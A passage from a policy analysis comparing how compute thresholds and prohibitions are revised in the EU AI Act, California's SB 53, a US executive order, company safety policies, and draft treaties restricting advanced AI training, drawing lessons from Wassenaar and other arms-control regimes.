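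The EU repeated the method the next year. Governments reported further commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting controls took effect on 20 November, 219 days later. They cover less powerful data-centre chips than the 2025 entries did, and more chipmaking equipment. That count excludes any time governments spent agreeing on the commitments. Even so, the coalition could act within a year on items that had no prospect of passing at Wassenaar. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicted that Norway, which is outside the EU, would make a corresponding update.

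Blocking the common list didn't preserve Russia's access to European goods either. The EU's sanctions prohibit selling Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, with some exceptions, so each EU-only entry automatically falls under that ban.

However, parallel lists leave gaps. Goods move freely within the EU, so before the common update, a company could have moved an item from a country that controlled it to one that didn't and exported it from there. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Some European governments also worry that a new bloc would target China and favour American firms. That objection is harder to make against a list that Russia has approved.

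### Was consensus worth its price?

Defenders of consensus can argue that Russia and others might never have accepted a list that a Western majority could rewrite. The Arrangement's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), had 17 member states that restricted exports to the communist bloc, and its list was clearly not a neutral standard. The Wassenaar Arrangement admitted Russia and several former communist countries at the start, and India joined in 2017. Members exchange information on arms transfers and refused sales. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without joining. In Molnár (2026), *General Debate Statement*, the head of the Arrangement's secretariat calls the lists "a global standard" and "a public good".

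Critics of consensus argue that it gives one hostile member control over everyone's list. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation grants that Russian membership brings some transparency, but reports that Russia's own exports to unstable regions didn't improve as expected and that Russia tends to treat information exchange as a chance to gather intelligence. The forum also never included China, so consensus didn't bring all the main rivals together.

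A government that can block a proposal permanently has less reason to bargain than one that can only delay it. Russia settled within about a year under the chemical treaty, where other states could outvote it. At Wassenaar, where they cannot, several proposals have stayed blocked for years. The comparison is imperfect because the war gave Russia less reason to cooperate with Western governments after 2022.

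Members may have tolerated the Russian veto because it does limited damage. Russia can keep an item off the common list, but it can't prevent Japan or the Netherlands from controlling that item themselves. SIPRI found no significant efforts in 2025 to dismantle the international instruments for arms and export control, although more states acted outside them. The Arrangement's survival is therefore weak evidence that states would tolerate the same veto in a system with no alternative.

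### Why a shared monitor is harder to work around

France can stop a shipment at its own border regardless of what is on Russia's list, but if members of an AI treaty share one monitor, it enforces one definition for all of them. Suppose 41 states want to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and one objects. The 41 could get around the objection only by splitting the definition, the monitor or the treaty, and no one has tried such a split with an automated enforcer.

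If one country objects to a stricter limit, the other 41 could have the monitor apply it only in their own territory. A developer could then move its training run to the country that objected, just as a buyer refused by one exporter can look for another. The consequences would be worse than with most exports, because a dangerous model trained in one country could harm people everywhere. Separate limits would work best if the objecting country had few advanced chips and the others refused to sell it more.

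They could also build a second monitor, but it would need its own sensors and staff, and the objecting state would have no reason to let it in. A second monitor could also only tighten the ban, because a run in a laboratory watched by both would have to satisfy both definitions. If the first monitor enforced an error like the intrusion-software entry, a better definition in the second would not help innocent users. To help them, states would have to disconnect the first monitor, which probably means leaving the treaty.

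A state with a veto might use it sparingly if it valued the shared monitor and believed the others would otherwise leave. It could equally demand concessions because the others would lose so much by leaving. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with only two council members, so one departure could end the ban.

The American response to the 2013 error would also be hard to copy. An AI treaty could let any member suspend a new rule on its own territory for, say, 90 days while engineers looked for mistakes. That would protect legitimate work from a faulty restriction, but a cluster of 160 H100 chips could finish a prohibited run in about ten weeks. The treaty would have to limit the suspension to certain uses or keep the old rule in force in the meantime.

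Provisional entries might deal with errors better. Each new prohibition would lapse after a year unless the members confirmed it, so removing a faulty one would not require winning a vote. If confirmation required consensus, however, one member could end a sound prohibition. A two-thirds vote would prevent that, but members would lose the guarantee against being outvoted that made consensus attractive.

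## Who can change the definitions in today's AI laws and company policies

A Wassenaar member that can't get the common list changed can still change its own law. Several laws and company policies already define which AI models they cover, and each definition has someone with the power to revise it. The table compares the main ones.

| Definition | What it triggers | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
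| EU AI Act: models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | A ban on sale and use | Parliament and the Council, by legislation |
| California's SB 53: models above 10²⁶ operations | Published safety information, incident reports | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
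| US Executive Order 14110: models above 10²⁶ operations (2023 to 2025) | Reports to the government | The Commerce Department, or the president by revoking the order |
| Company policies: dangerous capabilities | Stronger safeguards, and at Anthropic formerly a pause | The company itself |

Most of these definitions trigger duties, not bans. Under the EU law, developers add up their own computation and notify the regulator within two weeks of reaching the threshold. A developer whose model passes the threshold must evaluate it, reduce its risks, test it against attack, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The developer may still train the model. A wrong threshold therefore does much less harm than it would under a ban, where it could halt lawful work or let a prohibited system through.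 Governments may also be more willing to delegate the power to change a threshold when the consequences are smaller.

The EU's rules have come closer to a ban since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers still concern what a company may sell in Europe, and a company could train a model it never sells there.

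### The EU's computation threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* states that the Commission "shall" amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so by a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power granted by legislation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as a statutory duty to keep the threshold up to date.

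*Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the Commission to consult experts from each member state before it adopts the act. After adopting it, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so one country can't block a change alone.

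If consensus fails under the Montreal Protocol, supporters of a new limit need a large majority to adopt it. The AI Act instead requires opponents to gather a large majority to block a change, which makes a change much easier once the Commission wants one. A six-month wait would also make a computation limit wrong by a factor of only 1.7 if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or 2.4 if they become six times as efficient. Neither figure includes the time the Commission takes to prepare the act.

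The European Parliament and the Council can also take the power away. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act, restates that the Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024, and that the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before it ends. Either institution may revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force stay in force, so revocation would prevent further bad thresholds without removing any already set. An AI treaty could provide that revoking the authority's power also suspends the most recent change it made to loosen the rules.

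Nobody has used this procedure to change the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, citing an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold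 within months. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10²⁵ in September 2026, 25 months after the law entered into force.

The delay shows how much depends on who may propose a change. Under the delegated procedure, Parliament and the Council can reject the Commission's figure, but they would have to pass a law to substitute their own. The words "when necessary" also let the Commission argue that it doesn't have to act yet. An AI ban could make delay harder by setting a fixed date by which the authority must either propose a new limit or publish its reasons for keeping the old one.

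A ban on a fixed level of capability needs a lower compute limit as algorithms improve. The EU threshold, by contrast, is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day. As ordinary developers use more computation, models that are no longer among the most advanced will exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Article 51 also mentions algorithmic improvements, which can be a reason to lower it. Drafters of a ban who borrow the phrase "state of the art" would give the revision authority an argument for loosening the limit every time the technology advanced. They should instead specify the capability that the limit is supposed to track.

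### Other ways the Commission can change who is covered

The European Commission can do more than change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that a delegated act could add further thresholds. The Commission can also designate a single model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, and the Commission may update them by delegated act, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Article 52. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

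Designation can cover an efficient model that stays under a computation limit, but only if somebody knows about the model. The EU can wait until a company is about to sell the model, whereas an authority enforcing a development ban would need the same power over planned training runs, for which it would have much weaker evidence.

The Commission set another number without a delegated act. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes guidelines under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The Commission treats developers whose models fall below that figure as outside the rules for such models. The figure is a hundredth of the one in Article 51 and affects many more developers, but Parliament and the Council have no three-month veto over guidelines. Courts make the final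 decision on what the Act means, so the figure is less firm than a legal threshold. An automated monitor would enforce the number the same way whether it came from a law or from guidance, which is a reason to put every number the monitor uses through the formal procedure.

### The EU's list of prohibited practices

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images. The Commission can't add to this list by delegated act. It can propose a change, but Parliament and the Council must pass it as legislation, and they first did so in 2026.

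The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Much of it postponed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Written comments on the second compromise draft were due by 26 February 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects those from 21 governments. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

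The Omnibus added two prohibitions, both applying from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for either purpose. It also may not sell a general system that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble states that the bans should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Even the strictest part of the AI Act therefore does not restrict development, the activity that an AI development ban would stop.

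Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. As safeguards improve, companies will have to do more to comply, even though nobody changes the text. Such a standard doesn't go out of date the way a number does, but somebody has to judge each case, as with the chemical treaty's general ban.

The legislative route was formally slower than the delegated one, but it produced a result while the computation threshold stayed the same. Politicians wanted to be seen to address the public scandal over artificial sexual images, whereas few voters had heard of the threshold. The Omnibus also had a deadline, because the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The postponement took effect six days before that date.

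The same regulation that tightened the list of bans also delayed other rules. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. These bodies had no right to amend the Act, but their delays helped postpone some of its rules by 16 months. If an AI treaty required an agreed measurement standard before the monitor could enforce a new limit, whoever wrote the standard could delay the limit by finishing late.

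The Omnibus also gave the Commission the power to limit some of the duties on high-risk systems by delegated act. The Commission may do this only where product-safety law already provides equivalent protection, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. An AI treaty could let its authority grant exemptions on a similar condition. The condition would have little effect unless a court or another independent body could check that it was met before the monitor began to allow the exempted runs.

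### California: an agency advises and the legislature decides

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish safety information and report critical incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

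The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first are due by 1 January 2027, with new ones every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the definition will cover its model, and whether outsiders could verify this. The definitions change only if lawmakers pass a bill and the governor signs it, or if the legislature overrides a veto.

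SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have let a state agency set the computation threshold by regulation from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 leaves that choice to elected politicians, who can amend a definition without waiting for the department's advice. Unlike the Commission under the delegated procedure, the department therefore can't keep an old threshold in force by staying silent.

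The yearly date would suit an AI ban because somebody must review the definition even when nobody is demanding a change. The weakness is that lawmakers have no duty to vote on the recommendations. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, each year they ignored them would leave a ban's limit another three times too high. A treaty could require its council to vote on each recommendation within a set number of days, or provide that a recommended tightening takes effect unless the council rejects it.

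### A presidential order and its revocation

Section 4.2 of President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report to the government, and to update that definition regularly. The secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but didn't need their consent or a vote in Congress.

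The order applied temporary conditions until the department set its own. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept the better-known general figure for models but raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits a second, which would have removed some clusters from the reporting duty.

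The department never finished that rule. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. That ended both the thresholds and the instruction for the department to update them. Trump didn't have to argue that 10²⁶ was the wrong number or follow the procedure for changing it.

A revision procedure, however carefully designed, lasts only as long as the legal act that contains it. This is a weakness of executive orders, although their defenders can fairly answer that Congress hadn't passed a comparable law and that a temporary rule was better than none. An order also lets a government act quickly when the technology changes. A treaty would have the same weakness if a president or prime minister could withdraw from it alone and at once. States that want any loosening of the limit to be slow and well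 supported therefore need to make withdrawal slow too. Otherwise, a government that loses a vote on the limit can leave to escape the result.

### Companies that revise their own limits

Company safety policies have promised the closest thing to a development ban, but the company that a limit restricts can also change it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep pace with their capabilities. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and an internal safety officer proposed changes, and the board of directors approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

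Anthropic has changed the policy when it was about to matter. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard so it no longer covered some employees who might try to steal the model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news site Semafor, reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on public safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

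Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would then set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told TIME that he found the change understandable but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

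OpenAI wrote a similar release clause into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as its terms of use.

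The clause has a sensible purpose, since a safeguard may achieve little once anyone can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. Its conditions also make an unannounced change harder. But OpenAI decides whether those conditions have been met, when a competitor's release gives it a commercial reason to decide that they have. And if OpenAI only has to remain more protective than the rival, its standard may fall almost as low as that of the least careful developer.

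The companies' main argument would be much weaker under a working ban, because the monitor would stop their competitors too. But a government that suspected a rival country of training in secret would make a similar argument and ask for the same right to relax its limits. It would then be judging the evidence for its own case. A treaty could give that judgement to a body on which neither country has a majority.

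California's SB 53 puts an outside check on company policies. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company that expects to break its own rule can avoid the penalty by weakening the rule first, as long as the framework still covers the subjects the law lists.

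## Revision clauses in draft treaties against superintelligence

None of these laws lets an outside body stop a developer from training a very large model. Two draft treaties from MIRI would, and both contain clauses for changing the definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is a November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues. They share much of their wording and start from the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they give different councils power over that limit. The council in the book draft has 15 member states and decides most questions by majority. The council in the November draft consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

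MIRI warns in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that its staff aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. Some of the gaps in the texts are probably slips that a treaty lawyer would catch, but they would still cause trouble for engineers who had to write such a treaty into a monitor's software, because a program can't get clarification from the drafters.

### Which body may change which layer

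The book draft creates a conference of all member states, which meets at least once a year, and a council with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A Director-General runs a technical secretariat under them. The November draft has the two-country council and a technical body, also under a Director-General, but no conference.

| Layer | Book draft | November draft |
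|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and voting rules | All member states, with none against | The United States and China together |
| Operational definition | A council majority; the conference for details in annexes | The technical body, unless either country vetoes |
| Numerical limits and research lists | A council majority, or the Director-General alone for 30 days | The technical body, unless either country vetoes, or the Director-General alone for 30 days |
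| Exemptions | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless either country vetoes |
| Detection rules | A council majority; for cluster size, also the Director-General alone for 30 days | The technical body, unless either country vetoes; for cluster size, also the Director-General alone for 30 days |

The book draft strongly protects the treaty's purpose. A third of the member states must support considering an amendment, and a single negative vote then defeats it. But MIRI's *Article XIV* adds that a proposal the council recommends counts as approved unless a state rejects it within 90 days. A government that misses the deadline therefore accepts a new purpose by saying nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for its simplified changes, but an objection there leads to a vote, whereas here it seems to defeat the proposal.

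In the November draft, the two council members can rewrite the purpose as soon as they agree, and no other country has to ratify the change. Other states may send recommendations, but the council does not have to adopt them. The purpose is therefore only slightly harder to change than the computation limit.

The book draft also leaves important details to annexes, which the conference revises on the council's recommendation. These would include a more precise definition of an AI chip and the rules for distributing the ten elected seats among regions. The conference could therefore apparently change who gets a vote without an amendment, although changing the voting procedure requires one. The text doesn't specify the majority required for the conference's decisions either.

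In the November draft, the list of articles whose definitions the technical body may change leaves out Article VIII, which restricts research. Article VIII itself provides for changes through the same procedure, so the omission looks like a mistake. A government that disliked a new research restriction could still cite the omission to argue that the technical body had exceeded its powers.

### A council of fifteen

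Under the book draft, the Director-General proposes a new limit and the council tries to reach consensus. If the members don't agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting can adopt the limit. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can change the limit for every member state. Fewer would be enough if abstainers count as not voting, as they do in the UN General Assembly. Another article refers to "a majority vote from the Executive Council", which might instead mean eight of the council's fifteen members.

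Exempting one project from the ban takes more votes than loosening the ban for everyone. An exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the council, which means ten votes if the fraction applies to the whole membership, or seven if it applies to a meeting of ten. Suppose a company wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all 15 members attend, and eight support the request. The exemption fails, but the same eight could then raise the general limit to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would let this company and every other developer go ahead.

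The Director-General offers some protection, because the secretariat makes its proposals through that office. Appointing or recalling a Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, so eight members can't install a more willing one on their own. But if the Director-General already favours a higher limit, nothing prevents the eight from adopting it. MIRI could fix this by requiring at least as many votes to loosen a limit for everyone as to grant an exemption.

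The quorum also gives a minority more power than the voting rule alone does. Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit in an emergency, and the council must confirm the change within 30 days. Nine members want to keep it and six don't. If all of them attend, the change survives. If the six stay away, the remaining nine are too few for a quorum, so the council can't vote and the change lapses. If emergency tightenings instead stayed in force until the council held a valid vote, the six would gain nothing by staying away, but the nine might then have no reason to compromise.

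The permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no vetoes. The ten elected members could therefore meet without them and change the limit by six votes to four. The United States and China, both permanent members, seem unlikely to accept this for an industry they dominate.

### A council of two

The November draft removes that possibility by giving each country a veto. Scher and colleagues say this reflects geopolitical realities, since no agreement would work without both countries and their influence would probably bring in most others. They also argue that the agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties must approve a change.

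That second argument is right about vetoes but not about size. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of accepting a sound proposal, independently of the others. The proposal passes 81% of the time if two members have vetoes, but only 21% of the time if fifteen do. If fifteen members decide by majority instead, it is almost certain to pass. Real governments don't decide independently, so these figures are only illustrative. A large council without vetoes can act quickly, for example by using a deadline like the 24-hour one in the book draft. The stronger reason for a small council is that the two leading powers might not accept a larger one.

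Other countries would have no vote on amendments, though the council's two members may invite selected states to join their discussions. A country that objects to an amendment can withdraw only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, it must hand over or disable its monitored chip clusters. Afterwards it still faces sanctions, and as a last resort military action, if others find credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. The council can expand, but the draft leaves the terms to negotiation.

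The vetoes matter most after an emergency. Suppose someone publishes a training method that cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, which is one estimate of the transformer's effect. The Director-General lowers the limit the same day from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. After 30 days, the lower limit needs both countries' approval. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers can lawfully train a model that would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the new method. The country whose developers are best placed to use the method has the most to gain from refusing.

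Unlike an emergency change, an ordinary change seems to stand unless a member vetoes it. A Director-General who expects one government to stall should therefore start an ordinary change on the same day as the emergency one. But the draft sets no deadline for a veto, so the people running a monitor wouldn't know when an unopposed change had become final.

The draft contains a fallback, perhaps by accident, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If either country let the emergency limit lapse, the other's inspectors could still refuse any run above 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Loosening the ban for declared runs therefore requires both countries to agree. This is the better arrangement if mistakenly loosening the ban is harder to repair than mistakenly tightening it.

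This fallback would disappear if an automated monitor replaced the inspectors and checked only the number. The monitor's designers could preserve the fallback by having the software wait for two approvals before each run. Even then, it wouldn't cover the size at which clusters come under monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. If one country lets an emergency change to either rule lapse, the other country can't restore the change by refusing permits.

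### Thirty days without a vote

Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research "where inaction poses a security risk". Neither restricts this power to tightening the rules. The phrase seems meant for new dangers, but a Director-General could also use it to justify loosening the rules, for example because a state outside the treaty might be close to training a powerful model, or because hospitals might need a better AI system to defend their networks against attack.

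Temporarily loosening the rules could do permanent damage. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, a data centre with 100,000 of them would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, or 260 times the limit. A model trained in that time would still exist after the old limit returned. Loosening the research rules temporarily could likewise let someone publish a method that nobody can withdraw.

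Scher and colleagues write that their agreement resists short-term pressure to relax the limits because relaxing them takes consensus in the council. However, only amendments require consensus. An ordinary change to a limit passes unless it is vetoed, and an emergency change needs no council approval for the first 30 days. Drafters could keep the emergency power's benefits, and most of its speed, by letting the Director-General use it only to prohibit more.

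Even if the Director-General could only tighten the rules, an unjustified order could interrupt lawful work for a month, and neither draft prevents the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. A ban on repeating an order without new evidence would be a sensible addition. It is also unclear whether an American or Chinese veto could end an order early. If a veto could do so on the first day, the emergency power would be much weaker than it looks. The November draft gives each country a veto over the technical body's decisions, and the Director-General heads that body. MIRI describes the updates as lasting "up to" 30 days, which fits either reading.

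### What a delay costs

Each year that states delay lowering a limit, algorithmic progress makes it too high by a further factor of *g*. The table shows the result for several delays.

| Delay | Where it occurs | Too high by, if *g* = 3 | Too high by, if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency order in both MIRI drafts | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 90 days | Period for rejecting an amendment in the book draft | 1.3 | 1.6 |
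| 1 year | A yearly conference | 3 | 6 |
| 600 days | The listing of new nerve agents under the chemical treaty | 6 | 19 |
| 3 years | Interval between review conferences in both MIRI drafts | 27 | 216 |

If progress is steady, a council that met every month or two could keep the limit within about a third of its intended value without any emergency power, even at the sixfold rate. An emergency power is useful against a sudden jump, such as the factor of 7.2 in the example, because a developer might start a run with the new method before the council could meet.

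The November draft also guards against jumps with a list of approved techniques. Runs above 10²² FLOP may not use a new method until the technical body adds it to the list. The emergency power would matter less for these runs than for clusters of up to 16 H100s, which nobody monitors. If a new method made such clusters dangerous, the Director-General could lower the permitted size at once, but officials would need longer to find the chips. The draft gives states 120 days after it enters into force to locate and register their clusters, and the drafters expect even the current size limit to be hard to enforce.

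The technical body can propose changes at any time, so revisions need not wait for the review conferences. The three years between conferences would otherwise be far too long, and Scher and colleagues note that the interval might need shortening. The conferences would be better suited to reviewing the revision procedure, for instance by checking whether either country had used its veto to protect its own developers.

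### The office that interprets the research ban

A division called Research Controls would both interpret and modify the research ban. It would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled research under supervision. The division may act on requests from researchers and organisations, so companies could ask it directly for a change.

The two drafts give the division different amounts of discretion. The book draft restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use. The November draft restricts only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to get there. It also protects research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. The narrower wording would leave much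 harmless work unrestricted, but the division would have to decide what counts as significant. If a hospital's researchers found a way to train image models with half the data, and the method might also work for general systems, the book draft would almost certainly restrict it, while its status under the November draft would depend on a ruling.

Scher and colleagues defend this kind of office by comparing it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which helps decide what counts as restricted nuclear information. Private researchers can come across such information by accident, so they need an office that can answer quickly. A separate body for every question would slow the answers down. But an office that can call a change an interpretation can easily bypass the council.

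Each member state would send a representative to the division. If most countries joined, the division would have well over a hundred members, and neither draft explains how they would settle disagreements. The Director-General might end up deciding most contested questions, or the permanent staff might, by drafting the answers.

A treaty could limit this power and keep the fast answers by requiring that any ruling that departs from the division's earlier rulings go to the council. The division would need to keep a record of its past rulings that others could search. Council members could read the full record even if security required a shorter public version.

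An automated monitor probably couldn't enforce most of the research ban, since much of the relevant work needs little computation. The draft relies instead on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside organisations. But the monitor might compare a developer's training code with the list of approved techniques. Someone would then have to decide whether the monitor should treat a modified technique as approved. A lenient decision would loosen the ban for every developer who used that technique, without changing the list.

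### Tests that inform a revision

Both drafts let the technical staff test models from declared training runs to learn whether the limits need revision. Scher and colleagues permit supervised runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP partly because these runs would show how much algorithms were improving despite the research ban. Staff could also retest old models, since a new way of prompting a model can improve its performance without further training.

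The approved list protects the ban against new methods, but it would weaken these tests. Lawful developers can't use an unlisted method in a run above 10²² FLOP, so the people who set the limit can't learn from those developers' models how well it works. A secret project using such a method might train a far more capable model than any the staff had tested with the same amount of computation. The technical body could train its own test models with suspicious methods, perhaps under the exemption for safety evaluations, but it would then be doing some of the research the treaty restricts.

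The staff also choose the tests and may change them. In the book draft, member states may receive a summary of the results, and the Director-General decides whether to release more. A council of 15 would therefore often have to vote on a limit without seeing the evidence in detail. The November draft is better on this point for the United States and China. The technical body must give them all the information it receives or generates, so each could ask its own experts to check a proposed limit before deciding whether to veto it. Other states have no right to this information.

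Neither draft obliges anyone to act on the test results. The staff "may" require tests, and the tests "inform" the decision. A treaty could instead require the Director-General to propose lowering the limit, or publish reasons for not doing so, whenever a model trained with less than half the permitted computation reached a capability named in advance. This would tie the limit back to the capability it stands for, but it would also give the people who write the tests considerable power over the limit.

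### An earlier compute cap and a later plan for loosening

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a much shorter draft treaty with the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also sets a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, above which states must regulate development. According to the text, both numbers are imperfect, and dangerous systems will need less computation over time. States would meet at least once a year to review the two numbers.

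The draft doesn't settle who may change the thresholds. The yearly conference reviews them, but the power to adjust them goes to an international agency whose creation the states promise only to negotiate. The text has no voting rule for either body. Until the agency existed, the general law of treaties would presumably apply, and a change would bind only the states that accepted it. The emergency article requires governments to practise stopping a dangerous training run, but it gives nobody the power to lower the limit quickly.

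The agency would also study how to control very powerful AI, and it could lift the upper limit if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. It would then be judging whether its own research had succeeded. MIRI's drafts avoid this conflict of interest because the technical staff they propose would test models but have no programme to build superintelligence.

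The unit of measurement would also need revision. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a monitor that applied the definition literally might count almost nothing. Both MIRI drafts count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. The yearly conference could discuss this problem, but the threshold clause covers only the two limits, not the definition of FLOP.

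Drafters also disagree about where the limit should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four set numerical limits. Those four prohibit training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That thousandfold difference equals about 6.3 years of algorithmic progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 3.9 years if they improve sixfold. States that started with the highest threshold would need several years' worth of tightening to reach the protection MIRI wants on the first day.

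Most of this work concerns how to keep a limit strict. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when states should relax one, a question he thinks has had little attention. He surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most covered only how a single state could leave.

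Finke explains why such conditions are hard to write. An accurate condition would depend on whether AI had become safe to develop, but states might never agree that it had been met. A condition that everyone can verify, such as a date, may have little to do with safety. Developers would also work to satisfy whatever condition the treaty named, whether or not this reduced the danger, and others might try to keep the ban in place after it had served its purpose. MIRI's drafts largely defer the problem. They have unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions in the accompanying report, not in the treaty text.

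Finke recommends a fixed period during which the limit stays in force. A new organisation, founded at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions for safe development and specify them at the end. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of the notice MIRI requires. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because members would want time to respond if an outside country began to catch up.

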